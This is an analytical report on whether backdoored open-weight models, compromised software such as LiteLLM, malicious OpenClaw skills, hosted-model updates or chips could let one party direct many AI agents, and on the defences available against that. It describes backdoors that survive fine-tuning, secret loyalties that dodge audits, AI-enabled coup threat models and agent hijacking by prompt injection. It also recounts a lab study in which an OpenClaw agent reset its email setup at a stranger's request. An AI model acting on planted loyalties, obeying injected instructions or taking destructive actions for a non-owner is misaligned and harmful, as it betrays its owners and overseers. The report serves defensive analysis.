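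Some companies may give downloaded models more access because they trust their own servers. Cohere says companies and government contractors commonly believe that data cannot leave the building if they host the model themselves. Cohere has an interest in questioning this belief because it sells to the same customers, but its objection is sound. Self-hosting means that requests need not pass through the developer's servers, but it does not limit what an agent does with a network connection or account its owner has provided.

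The access an agent needs also depends on the behaviour. Few agents may be able to make large purchases, but every coding agent has the access it needs to write insecure code. That takes only permission to write code, which an owner can't withhold without making the agent useless.

### A rough estimate

The following figures are invented, and serve only to show how the factors combine. Suppose there are a million agents. Of these, 30% share a model with a backdoor, half of those keep the planted behaviour after customisation, and a fifth of the remainder have the access it needs:

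1,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 30,000

Halving any one factor halves the result, because the factors are multiplied. The table changes one factor at a time and then all three together. The values for keeping the behaviour are the lowest and highest success rates that Zhan and colleagues measured after both stages of clean training. The other values are invented.

| Factor | Low value | Agents left | High value | Agents left |
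|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share using the model | 10% | 10,000 | 60% | 60,000 |
| Share keeping the behaviour | 7% | 4,200 | 76% | 45,600 |
| Share with the needed access | 1% | 1,500 | 50% | 75,000 |
| All three | as above | 70 | as above | 228,000 |

The highest result is more than 3,000 times the lowest, a range too wide to show how large the danger is. The calculation does show that better data on what agents have permission to do would help most, because researchers have hardly any. They have some data on how widely people use each model and how well backdoors survive training.

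The calculation also treats the factors as independent, but companies that give agents access to money might prefer hosted models, or customise downloaded ones more heavily. If 5% of the agents that kept the behaviour had the needed access, rather than 20%, the result would fall from 30,000 to 7,500.

How many agents act also depends on the signal. If it were a piece of text that reached a tenth of the 30,000 agents, 3,000 would act. A date might reach nearly all of the agents running that day.

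### Would the owners notice in time?

How quickly widespread use would expose a backdoor in a popular model depends on how often the trigger occurs by accident. If a model handles 100 million requests a day and the trigger turns up once in ten billion requests, the behaviour would appear about once every 100 days. Somebody would then have to notice it, record it and realise that it was more than an ordinary error. A trigger based on a future date might not occur at all before that day, unless someone set a clock forward.

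A competitor's security test revealed the Qwen upload attempt about two months after the model's release, even though the behaviour was very rare. Ordinary use had not revealed it.

Discovery becomes much more likely once many agents start to act. If each owner independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing and reporting what happened, the chance that at least one does so is about 3% for 300 owners and 95% for 30,000. A party that used many of the agents it controlled would therefore find it hard to keep its control secret. It might avoid notice better by using a few at a time, but a date trigger would set off all the copies at once.

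Owners and agents are distinct in this calculation. If three companies each ran 10,000 of the 30,000 agents, there would be far fewer independent observers, but each company could shut down all of its agents as soon as it understood the problem.

One report also doesn't stop the other agents. Their owners have to hear about it, believe it and work out whether they are running the same model, perhaps under another name. How much this delay matters depends on what the agents do. A company can usually cancel an order the next day, but it can't recover deleted files without a backup, or take back confidential data that an agent has sent out.

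Use of a model therefore protects well against backdoors that act often and against long campaigns that involve many owners. It protects much less against a single attack that takes effect within minutes.

### Secret loyalties

The number of agents may matter less than where they work. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone attempting this needed help from many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did those people's jobs, a leader might no longer need their cooperation.

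A secret loyalty would let someone covertly use AI systems that appear to serve others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to instil loyalties that nobody else could detect. They add that a coup might need only a fraction of a country's armed forces, since a few battalions have sometimes succeeded when they could keep other forces from intervening.

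In principle, a loyal system could judge for itself when to act, so it would not need a message or a date to trigger it. That would remove one of the argument's weak points, but the system would have to be far more capable. It would have to recognise opportunities to help its secret principal and behave normally the rest of the time. Separate copies would also have to make compatible decisions without consulting each other.

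The argument depends heavily on who has the best AI. A company leader with much stronger systems than the staff or outside auditors might be able to use them to hide the loyalty, though auditors with equally good systems may be able to find it. The argument is mainly about future AI in armies and governments, so it is little help in judging the danger from today's downloaded models in ordinary offices.

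Researchers have begun to study simple versions of this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), they trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to secretly favour a particular actor under a private condition. They then tested audits in which the auditor was told anything from a general instruction to look for hidden objectives to the name of the favoured actor and a description of the loyalty's effects.

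Human reviewers confirmed the planted behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of checks on the three models, with 20 checks each. But when the researchers gave extreme prompts to the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the loyalty training, 70% of its outputs also looked loyal. The samples are too small for precise comparisons, but an auditor who saw one of these outputs could not have told whether it came from a planted loyalty or from a small model following an extreme prompt.

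## Has shared software or hardware ever given one party reach over many systems?

Attackers have reached thousands of organisations at once by hiding code in software those organisations already trusted. In 2026 they did this twice through LiteLLM, a package that many AI agents depend on. Both times they sought passwords and access to computers, and nobody has publicly shown that they used what they gained to direct large numbers of other people's agents.

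### Two precedents from ordinary software

Organisations use Orion, a program from the American company SolarWinds, to manage their computer networks. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* recounts that hackers got into Orion around September 2019 and tested whether they could insert code. They added their malware in February 2020, and between March and June SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to 18,000 customers in routine updates. The security company FireEye alerted SolarWinds that December.

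The hackers broke into far fewer organisations than they could have. HealthITSecurity's *White House* reports that the US government counted nine federal agencies and 100 private organisations, about 0.6% of those that downloaded the update. According to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, the hackers could break in only if the customer had installed the update and the network was connected to the internet, so that they could communicate with it. Those conditions would hardly exclude 99% of customers, so the hackers probably also chose a few valuable targets, which would have helped them stay hidden for so long.

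The second precedent was an accident. CrowdStrike, the company that tested DeepSeek's code, makes security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent automatic updates. CrowdStrike acknowledges in its *Executive Summary* (2024) that one of these updates crashed Windows systems on 19 July 2024. The update was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In that time it crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Hospitals and airlines had to suspend services.

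Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed, many of which kept restarting. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online ten days later. The affected organisations had very different networks, but this made little difference because the crash did not depend on what a computer was used for.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

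LiteLLM lets a program send requests to models from many companies through one interface. Developers use it in agents, sometimes without realising it, since it can be installed automatically with other packages that depend on it. It often has access to the keys for a company's paid AI accounts. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

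On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. TeamPCP had already tampered with Trivy, which LiteLLM's developers ran automatically on their code. The tampered copy gave the attackers the credentials to publish under LiteLLM's name.

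Counts of the downloads differ. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates, roughly 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so the sources mainly disagree about how long the files stayed up.

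The attack spread quickly because many systems fetch the newest version of a package every time they install it. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations worked this way. Hnyk also found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases. LiteLLM's own cloud service and its official container image, a ready-made copy of the software, used fixed versions and were not affected.

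The number of organisations that lost data is less clear. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK estimates the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines, the automated systems that build and test software. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, another company, Hudson Rock, found an archive of 433,909 stolen files. Of these, 118,829 were records from build machines, which Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 business domains.

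CloudSEK's number of pipelines is so close to the total number of files that CloudSEK may have counted files instead of pipelines. CloudSEK says its figures are reconstructed and need independent verification. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

The discovery was partly luck. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was testing an add-on for the coding tool Cursor that installed LiteLLM. A bug in the malware started so many processes that computers ran out of memory. Trend Micro believes the malware could otherwise have run undetected for days or weeks.

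PyPI received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and 13 reports in all, about one for every 9,200 downloads. That rate happens to be close to the earlier calculation's invented 1 in 10,000 chance that an owner would notice and report a problem. But it is a poor guide to how often people would report a quieter attack, because the bug made this one conspicuous. Many of the downloads also went to automated systems that nobody was watching.

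Schaumann (2026) warned in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a notice to a security mailing list, that the password-stealing malware also installed a backdoor. Here, "backdoor" means a hidden way into a computer, not hidden behaviour in a model. Trend Micro found that the backdoor survived restarts and regularly contacted a server for new software to run. Machines with different owners were therefore under one party's control, as in an ordinary botnet.

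Someone with that much access to a machine could interfere with any agent running on it, for example by changing its instructions or the text it receives. There is no public evidence that TeamPCP did this. The malware did not install the lasting access on automated build systems, which probably account for many of the downloads. Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to the group.

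### LiteLLM in October 2026

Seven months later, a different weakness led to a second malicious release. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a file that someone at the company published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained an administrator's key to the company's internal agent platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed software changes. Colleagues deleted the file about three hours later and noted that they had to cancel the key, but nobody did.

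On 10 October an attacker used the key to take control of the agent platform. The platform held a password-like token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The token gave the attacker an owner's powers over all of that code. Eleven days later the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM.

After the March attack, LiteLLM had introduced a release process with stronger checks. The attacker altered that process, then started the release with one employee's identity and approved it with another's. The official container images, which the March attack had not affected, now carried the malware. Users who trusted the official release channel would have had no reason to suspect them.

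The malicious version of LiteLLM went up at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The company noticed shortly before 13:00, PyPI froze the release by 13:23, and the company had removed the container images by 14:20. The security firm Wiz puts the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin's article appeared on 26 October.

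The attack continued after the files were removed. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud logins could access. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victims' expense. As with a botnet, one party uses resources that belong to many others, but the thief sends new requests to the models rather than taking over the victims' agents.

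Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the malware could both steal credentials and load further code from a remote source. It ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. The attacker may therefore have had continuing access to some machines, as in March.

The takeover of the internal platform is the clearest documented case here of an outsider gaining control of someone else's agents. The platform was one company's experimental system, and the attacker apparently wanted the token it contained, not the work its agents could do. Intruders have a reason to attack a system whose agents hold powerful credentials.

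### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source program that turns a model of the user's choice into a personal assistant with access to files, messages and online accounts. Users extend it with skills, which are add-ons available from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 the company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Of these, 335 used fake installation requirements to get a password stealer onto the user's computer.

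Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, found them with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. SC Media reports that Windows users who followed the instructions got a program that records what they type. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) says researchers found more than 230 harmful skills across ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. Many posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media.

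About 12% of the skills in Koi's audit were malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, classed 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious, or about 2%. The two audits used different methods, and their results would also depend on whether ClawHub had already removed the main campaign's skills. TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* reports that Palo Alto Networks researchers later found five more malicious skills that had got past ClawHub's automated scans. ClawHub removed those five and banned the accounts behind them.

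These are counts of skills, and there seems to be no reliable count of victims. The main campaign manipulated the user as much as the agent, since the user had to follow instructions to install other software. That software stole passwords and keystrokes. A thief could use the passwords to get into accounts the agent uses, but that is different from giving the agent orders.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, suggests that giving agents orders would not always be difficult. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Four ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, a researcher asked an agent that belonged to someone else to keep a secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its entire email setup after the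 researcher had approved this twice, and it lost access to its mail.

OpenClaw agents can also keep working after a conversation ends. By default they wake every 30 minutes and go through a checklist, and they can edit the files that contain their own instructions. An unwanted change to those files could affect an agent long after the person who caused it had gone. The agents in the study rarely used these features and usually asked humans what to do next.

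Shapira and colleagues deliberately chose risky settings that went against OpenClaw's security advice, giving the agents unrestricted access to their machines and letting strangers talk to them. Their study shows that such agents can obey the wrong person, but someone had to persuade each agent separately. It gives no evidence that one party could direct thousands of agents this way.

### Hosted models and automatic updates

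LiteLLM's attackers had to steal access to an update channel, but the operator of a hosted model already has one and can use it to change the model, its hidden instructions and the surrounding software. Rescorla considers the risk of a malicious supplier most serious for hosted models, because users cannot see what is running and the operator can make the system behave differently for particular customers.

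Rescorla points out that the operator could detect certain requests and send back harmful answers written separately, without altering the model. If the customer's agent has access to passwords, credit cards or files, it can act on those answers. In normal operation, a hosted service already meets several of the conditions for control discussed earlier, such as having a shared component and a way to send it a signal.

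| Component | Can the supplier change it later? | Can the supplier single out one customer? | Can the customer keep the old version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | No | Only through behaviour planted before release | Yes |
| Hosted model | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, by account or request | Only while the operator offers it |
| Package set to install the newest version | Yes, at the next installation | Possibly, if the code checks where it is running | Yes, by fixing the version |

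A test of a hosted model shows only how it behaved during that test. The operator could also recognise an auditor's account and treat it differently. If something goes wrong, outsiders may have a log of the answers but no copy of the model that produced them. By contrast, when Cohere reported the Qwen upload attempt, Check Point could run the same weights and replay the incident.

Special hardware can help a customer check which program a remote server is running. Apple and Meta use such hardware for some of their AI services. Rescorla notes that this check does not show that a secret model gives correct answers, and that most current systems of this kind cannot withstand an attacker with physical access to the machines. The operator of a hosted service has that access.

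Once a company has downloaded a model's weights, the supplier can no longer tamper with them or repair them. But few companies run weights without other software. A company might keep the same copy of Kimi K3 for a year while its agent software updates itself every week. Anyone who controlled that software could change what the agent is told, what it is allowed to do or what happens to its answers. The LiteLLM attacks did not involve model weights, but similar attacks could also affect companies that host their own models.

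### What could a chip do to an agent?

A model's calculations run on chips, mostly graphics processors from the American company Nvidia. Other software controls those chips:

- Firmware is a small program stored on a device that starts it and controls functions such as its power and speed.
- A driver is the part of the operating system that sends work to the chip.
- Remote management lets administrators restart a server or replace its firmware over a network. It often runs on a separate small processor that stays on when the rest of the server is off.

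Any of these could let someone disable a chip or slow it down without knowing which model it was running. An attack on the satellite company Viasat shows how many devices such access can reach. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers got into the network Viasat used to manage customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe stopped working.

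Making an agent order Alder kettles this way would be much harder. The chip multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and none of them is labelled as a kettle or an order. Malicious firmware might change some of these numbers, but random changes would tend to produce nonsense or a crash. To make the agent place the order, the attacker would need to know which model was running, where the software had put its weights, and which changes would have that effect.

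Large models are also spread over many chips. Even at four bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need at least 15 H20s. Different companies might divide the same model among their chips differently.

Drivers and remote management also give attackers an easier route that has little to do with the chip. A driver usually has extensive access to the operating system, and remote management can let someone reinstall it. An attacker with that access could read the agent's passwords or change its instructions, much as the LiteLLM malware might have done. Investigators could look for this with the methods they use for other malware.

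CertiK's model behaved differently on two machines because of its specially prepared weights, so this result does not show that a chip can steer an agent.

A remote command also could not reach a chip in a server with no outside connection. A manufacturer could build in a rule that needs no message, such as a licence that stops the chip from working after a certain date, but that would still only disable the machine.

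### China's questions about the H20

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip was mainly about tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia designed the chip to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government stopped sales there in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called backdoor security risks in the chip and to hand over supporting documents.

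The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors for remote access or control. In a company post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, added that the chips do not and should not have kill switches, which are hidden ways to turn them off remotely. He argued that hackers could find and misuse such a mechanism. He distinguished it from software that helps owners monitor or locate their machines with their knowledge.

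Both sides had interests in the dispute, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and the Chinese government wanted companies to buy more Chinese ones. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the chips contain a shutdown command, because a modern chip has billions of transistors and much of its firmware is secret. An investigator could end the argument by publishing a working command, but failing to find one is weaker evidence, because a search can miss it just as tests can miss a backdoor in a model.

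### Checking where a chip is

American proposals for location verification aim to stop chip smuggling. The US government restricts which AI chips companies may send to China, but smugglers can buy restricted chips in another country and move them there. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require restricted chips to have a means of location verification before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been taken somewhere unauthorized. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

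One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives after *t* seconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server cannot be more than

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. The division by two is there because the message has to go both ways. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that answered a server in Tokyo that quickly could not be in Beijing, which is about 2,100 kilometres from Tokyo.

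Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key that never leaves the chip, or another machine near the server could answer in its place. None of this requires access to the model or to an agent's activity.

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing monitoring software that customers could choose to install. Reuters reported that the software would be able to estimate a chip's location from such delays. The Chip Security Act had not become law by the end of that year.

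A location check would not by itself let anyone turn a chip off. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster said he was planning a bill that would also direct regulators to find ways to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Such a rule would create much of the power to disable machines that the Chinese regulator had asked about, but it would not let the American government choose what a Chinese company's agents do.

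## What can users, publishers and governments do about it?

A company that runs a downloaded model can limit the damage from a backdoor without finding it, because an agent can act only through the tools and accounts the company gives it. Publishers can make their models easier to check, and governments can test models or restrict their use. So far, governments' public work on open-weight models has mostly concerned other dangers, such as criminals using them for hacking.

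### Limits on what an agent can do

Suppose the kettle agent pays with a company card that has a limit of £200 a day. If the backdoor makes the agent start ordering Alder kettles and the accounts department notices after a week, the company loses at most £1,400. That maximum is the same whatever the trigger is, however often it works and however well the attacker hid the backdoor.

The bank enforces the £200 limit with ordinary software outside the model, so the company can test it by trying to spend £201. Telling the model to spend no more than £200 would protect the company much less, because the backdoor in the model's weights could make it ignore the instruction.

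A firewall can let the agent's machine contact only the addresses it needs. A block on network access stopped the Qwen upload attempt. But an agent can leak data through a service it is allowed to use, for example by attaching a confidential file to an email.

These limits are worth having even for a company that fully trusts the developer. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of what it calls agent hijacking, a kind of prompt injection in which an agent encounters malicious instructions while working on something else. In a simulated environment, some of the agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. An agent with no email account could not have sent the emails.

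The owner can require a person's approval for actions the agent does need to take. If the agent takes 500 actions a day and each takes a minute to check, approving everything would take more than eight hours. If only ten of them spend money, delete data or send something outside the company, approving those takes ten minutes. The reviewer has to see the actual command or order, since a backdoored model could describe it misleadingly. The approval also has to come from the right person. The OpenClaw agent that reset its own email setup had asked for permission twice, but from a researcher who was not its owner.

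Limits and approvals do little to prevent insecure code, because the owner wants the model to write code and the flaw may look like an ordinary mistake. A company can review and test the code as carefully as if a stranger had written it. It needs to do that anyway, because models write some insecure code in ordinary use, as DeepSeek-R1 did in CrowdStrike's tests (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

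These precautions make agents less useful. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation or compare today's kettle prices, and one that waits for approval can't finish a job overnight. The precautions also create more work for the owner. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, an organisation that runs a model itself has to manage access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing. A small firm may have nobody to do this.

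### Does it help to use several models?

A company could also divide its agents among several models, so that one backdoor can't affect them all. Suppose it runs 1,000 agents and each available model has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of containing a backdoor. The company can put all the agents on one model or 200 on each of five.

| | One model | Five unrelated models | Five models with a common ancestor |
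|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least some agents have a backdoor | 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 do | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Average number of agents with a backdoor | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the whole risk comes from the ancestor and that the backdoor survives in all five descendants.

Using several models leaves the average number of affected agents unchanged, but it makes a total failure far less likely and a partial one almost five times as likely. This helps if the company mainly fears losing all its purchasing agents at once. But if an attacker needs only one agent to copy the customer database, the company would be safer with one model.

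A company that uses five models also has five sets of weights, templates and code to audit. If it has the staff for one thorough audit a year, each model gets a fifth of that work. A reasonable compromise is to run the few agents with dangerous access on a single, carefully checked model and vary the models behind the rest.

The benefit of splitting agents between models depends on the models being unrelated, which a buyer can't tell from their names. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). A firm that split its agents between the two would still be relying on one base model. A shared base can be harder to spot when a company adapts another company's model and renames it.

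Models from rival companies may also have learned from the same material. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that six Chinese developers trained models on answers collected from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both allegedly used answers from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, among others. The agencies were concerned about copied abilities and do not claim that a backdoor spread this way. Errors and habits seem more likely to spread than a backdoor with a rare trigger, since few of the copied answers would contain the trigger. But a buyer should not count two models that may have learned from the same answers as fully independent.

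Even five unrelated models may depend on the same software. A firm that reached all five through LiteLLM would have been exposed to the attacks on that package.

### What publishers can make checkable

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, show how much a publisher can release. Along with the weights, the institute publishes the training data, the training code and many checkpoints from different stages of training. Its tool OLMoTrace lets anyone search that data for the exact wording of a model's answer.

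Checkpoints saved during training would help to show when a model learned a bad behaviour. Suppose a publisher releases 500 of them, evenly spaced, and an investigator tests the middle one. If it shows the behaviour, the model learned it in the first half of training, and otherwise in the second. The investigator then keeps halving the range, and needs about nine tests in total to find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the behaviour appeared. This works only if the model keeps the behaviour once it has learned it.

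With six trillion tokens of training text, roughly what the institute used for OLMo 3, that interval would contain about 12 billion tokens, which a program can search easily. The interval may not contain all of the planted documents, because a model can learn a backdoor gradually from documents scattered through the data, but finding a few would show the investigator what else to search for.

An auditor could also check whether the published data produced the weights by resuming training from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next. The two would not match exactly, so the auditor would have to repeat the run several times to learn how much difference is normal, and a small planted change might fall within that range. Repeating the training between every pair of checkpoints would also be expensive. If someone tampered with one interval between checkpoints out of 500, an auditor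 who repeated ten at random would have a 2% chance of picking it.

Most of these methods work best when somebody already suspects a specific behaviour. An auditor without a suspicion can search the data for odd repeated phrases, but a trigger made of ordinary text, like the one that worked best for Hu and colleagues, might not stand out. The publisher could also have left the poisoned documents out of the release. So even for OLMo, an outsider can't prove there is no backdoor. Full openness does give outsiders a much better chance of explaining a suspicious behaviour. If they'd had the training data for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they could have searched it for the name of the Beijing bucket themselves.

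Fully open models have also been smaller than the leading open-weight ones. The larger version of OLMo 3, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly 90 times as many. Commercial developers have reasons to keep their training data private, because it gives them an advantage over competitors and may include copyrighted text.

A developer that won't publish its data could let outside auditors examine the data, training logs and code in confidence. Customers would then have to trust the auditors, but an auditor with a reputation to lose may be easier to trust than an unfamiliar developer.

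Publishers could also document a model's provenance, including which base model they started from, who supplied the fine-tuning data and who changed the weights afterwards. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm. Signed records of each modification would expose a republisher who altered a model. They would do little against a dishonest developer, who could sign a false record.

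Timing matters too, because nobody can recall published weights. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access and later publishes the weights. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Delays this short allow some tests, but the Qwen upload attempt came to light about two months after that model's release.

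### What CAISI has tested

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its duties include assessing security vulnerabilities and harmful foreign influence in foreign AI systems. It has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models.

| Models | Published | What CAISI reported testing | Reported search for hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, Chinese government narratives | None in the published summary |
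| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability and cost | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, hacking skills, hijacking, safeguards | None |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking skills and safeguards | None |

The first evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

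GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it, though attacks that a program refined for each model succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the closed American models. Weak resistance to hijacking is therefore not inherent to Chinese models, and developers can improve it.

A model could ignore every malicious email CAISI sent it and still obey a secret phrase. Scores for ability don't reveal backdoors either. The CAISI (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, found that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones and cheap to run, but neither finding shows whether anyone tampered with it.

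CAISI could look for backdoors. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, and with that access it could also use scanners like Microsoft's. The scanners would miss some backdoors, but CAISI could report which kinds it had looked for. It ran a quantised copy and confirmed that its scores on two ability tests matched those the developer had published. For a backdoor search, it would have to test both the quantised and unquantised versions.

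NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will work through the General Services Administration to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. The purchase would be a natural point to require a search for backdoors, since a buyer can refuse a model before anyone depends on it.

### Bans, purchasing rules and disclosure

Early restrictions mostly targeted DeepSeek's hosted app. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia banned its products from government devices. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on China accused the app of sending American users' data to China. These concerns don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs them without an internet connection, but a backdoor in the weights would still affect that person.

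The US Commerce Department examined in 2025 whether to put several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, which would in effect have blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence. By July 2026 the administration was discussing regulatory pressure, purchasing restrictions and security warnings instead of a ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer over the alleged copying of American models.

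A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the aim was to discourage their use without new restrictions, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

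As of early December 2026, American companies can still legally download and run Chinese open-weight models. The main restrictions apply to government purchases and devices.

A rule requiring disclosure of which models agents run on could help after someone finds a backdoor, because the owners of affected agents first have to learn that they are running the model. The rule would not find the backdoor itself. Disclosing only "we use Qwen" would be too vague, since Alibaba has released hundreds of Qwen models. A private inventory of exact versions and base models would be more useful than a public notice, and would give an attacker less information about whom to target.

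A ban on use would reduce the number of agents that one Chinese developer could reach, but it would be hard to enforce against people who run private copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. A government has the most leverage over its own purchases and over suppliers and large companies that keep records of their software.

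### The case for restriction

After a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China argued for stronger action in a joint report on 20 November. They had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind Cursor.

The committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect models to be harder to trace because companies can adapt and rename them, and they say replacing one can take months. Their point about cost is fair, but a supplier of network equipment can keep sending updates to its customers, while a developer cannot alter weights that someone has already downloaded. The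 comparison therefore fits Chinese hosted services better than downloaded models.

The committees also stress that the developers answer to the Chinese government. There is good evidence that Chinese rules shape what these models do. CAISI measured the effect in the models' answers to political questions, and CrowdStrike found a possible side effect in the code DeepSeek generates. Neither result shows that the Chinese government ordered a backdoor. But a government that can tell a company what its model must say about Tibet may also be able to make secret demands, and an American court would have little power to compel the company's engineers to testify.

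The committees are right that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, but the same is true of American models. Nobody can prove that gpt-oss-120b is free of backdoors, for example, so the inability to verify a model is not by itself a reason to single out Chinese developers. When a model can't be verified, it matters more whether its developer can be trusted. An American agency can reasonably treat a company under a rival government differently from one that American law can reach, and a Chinese agency could make the same argument about American models.

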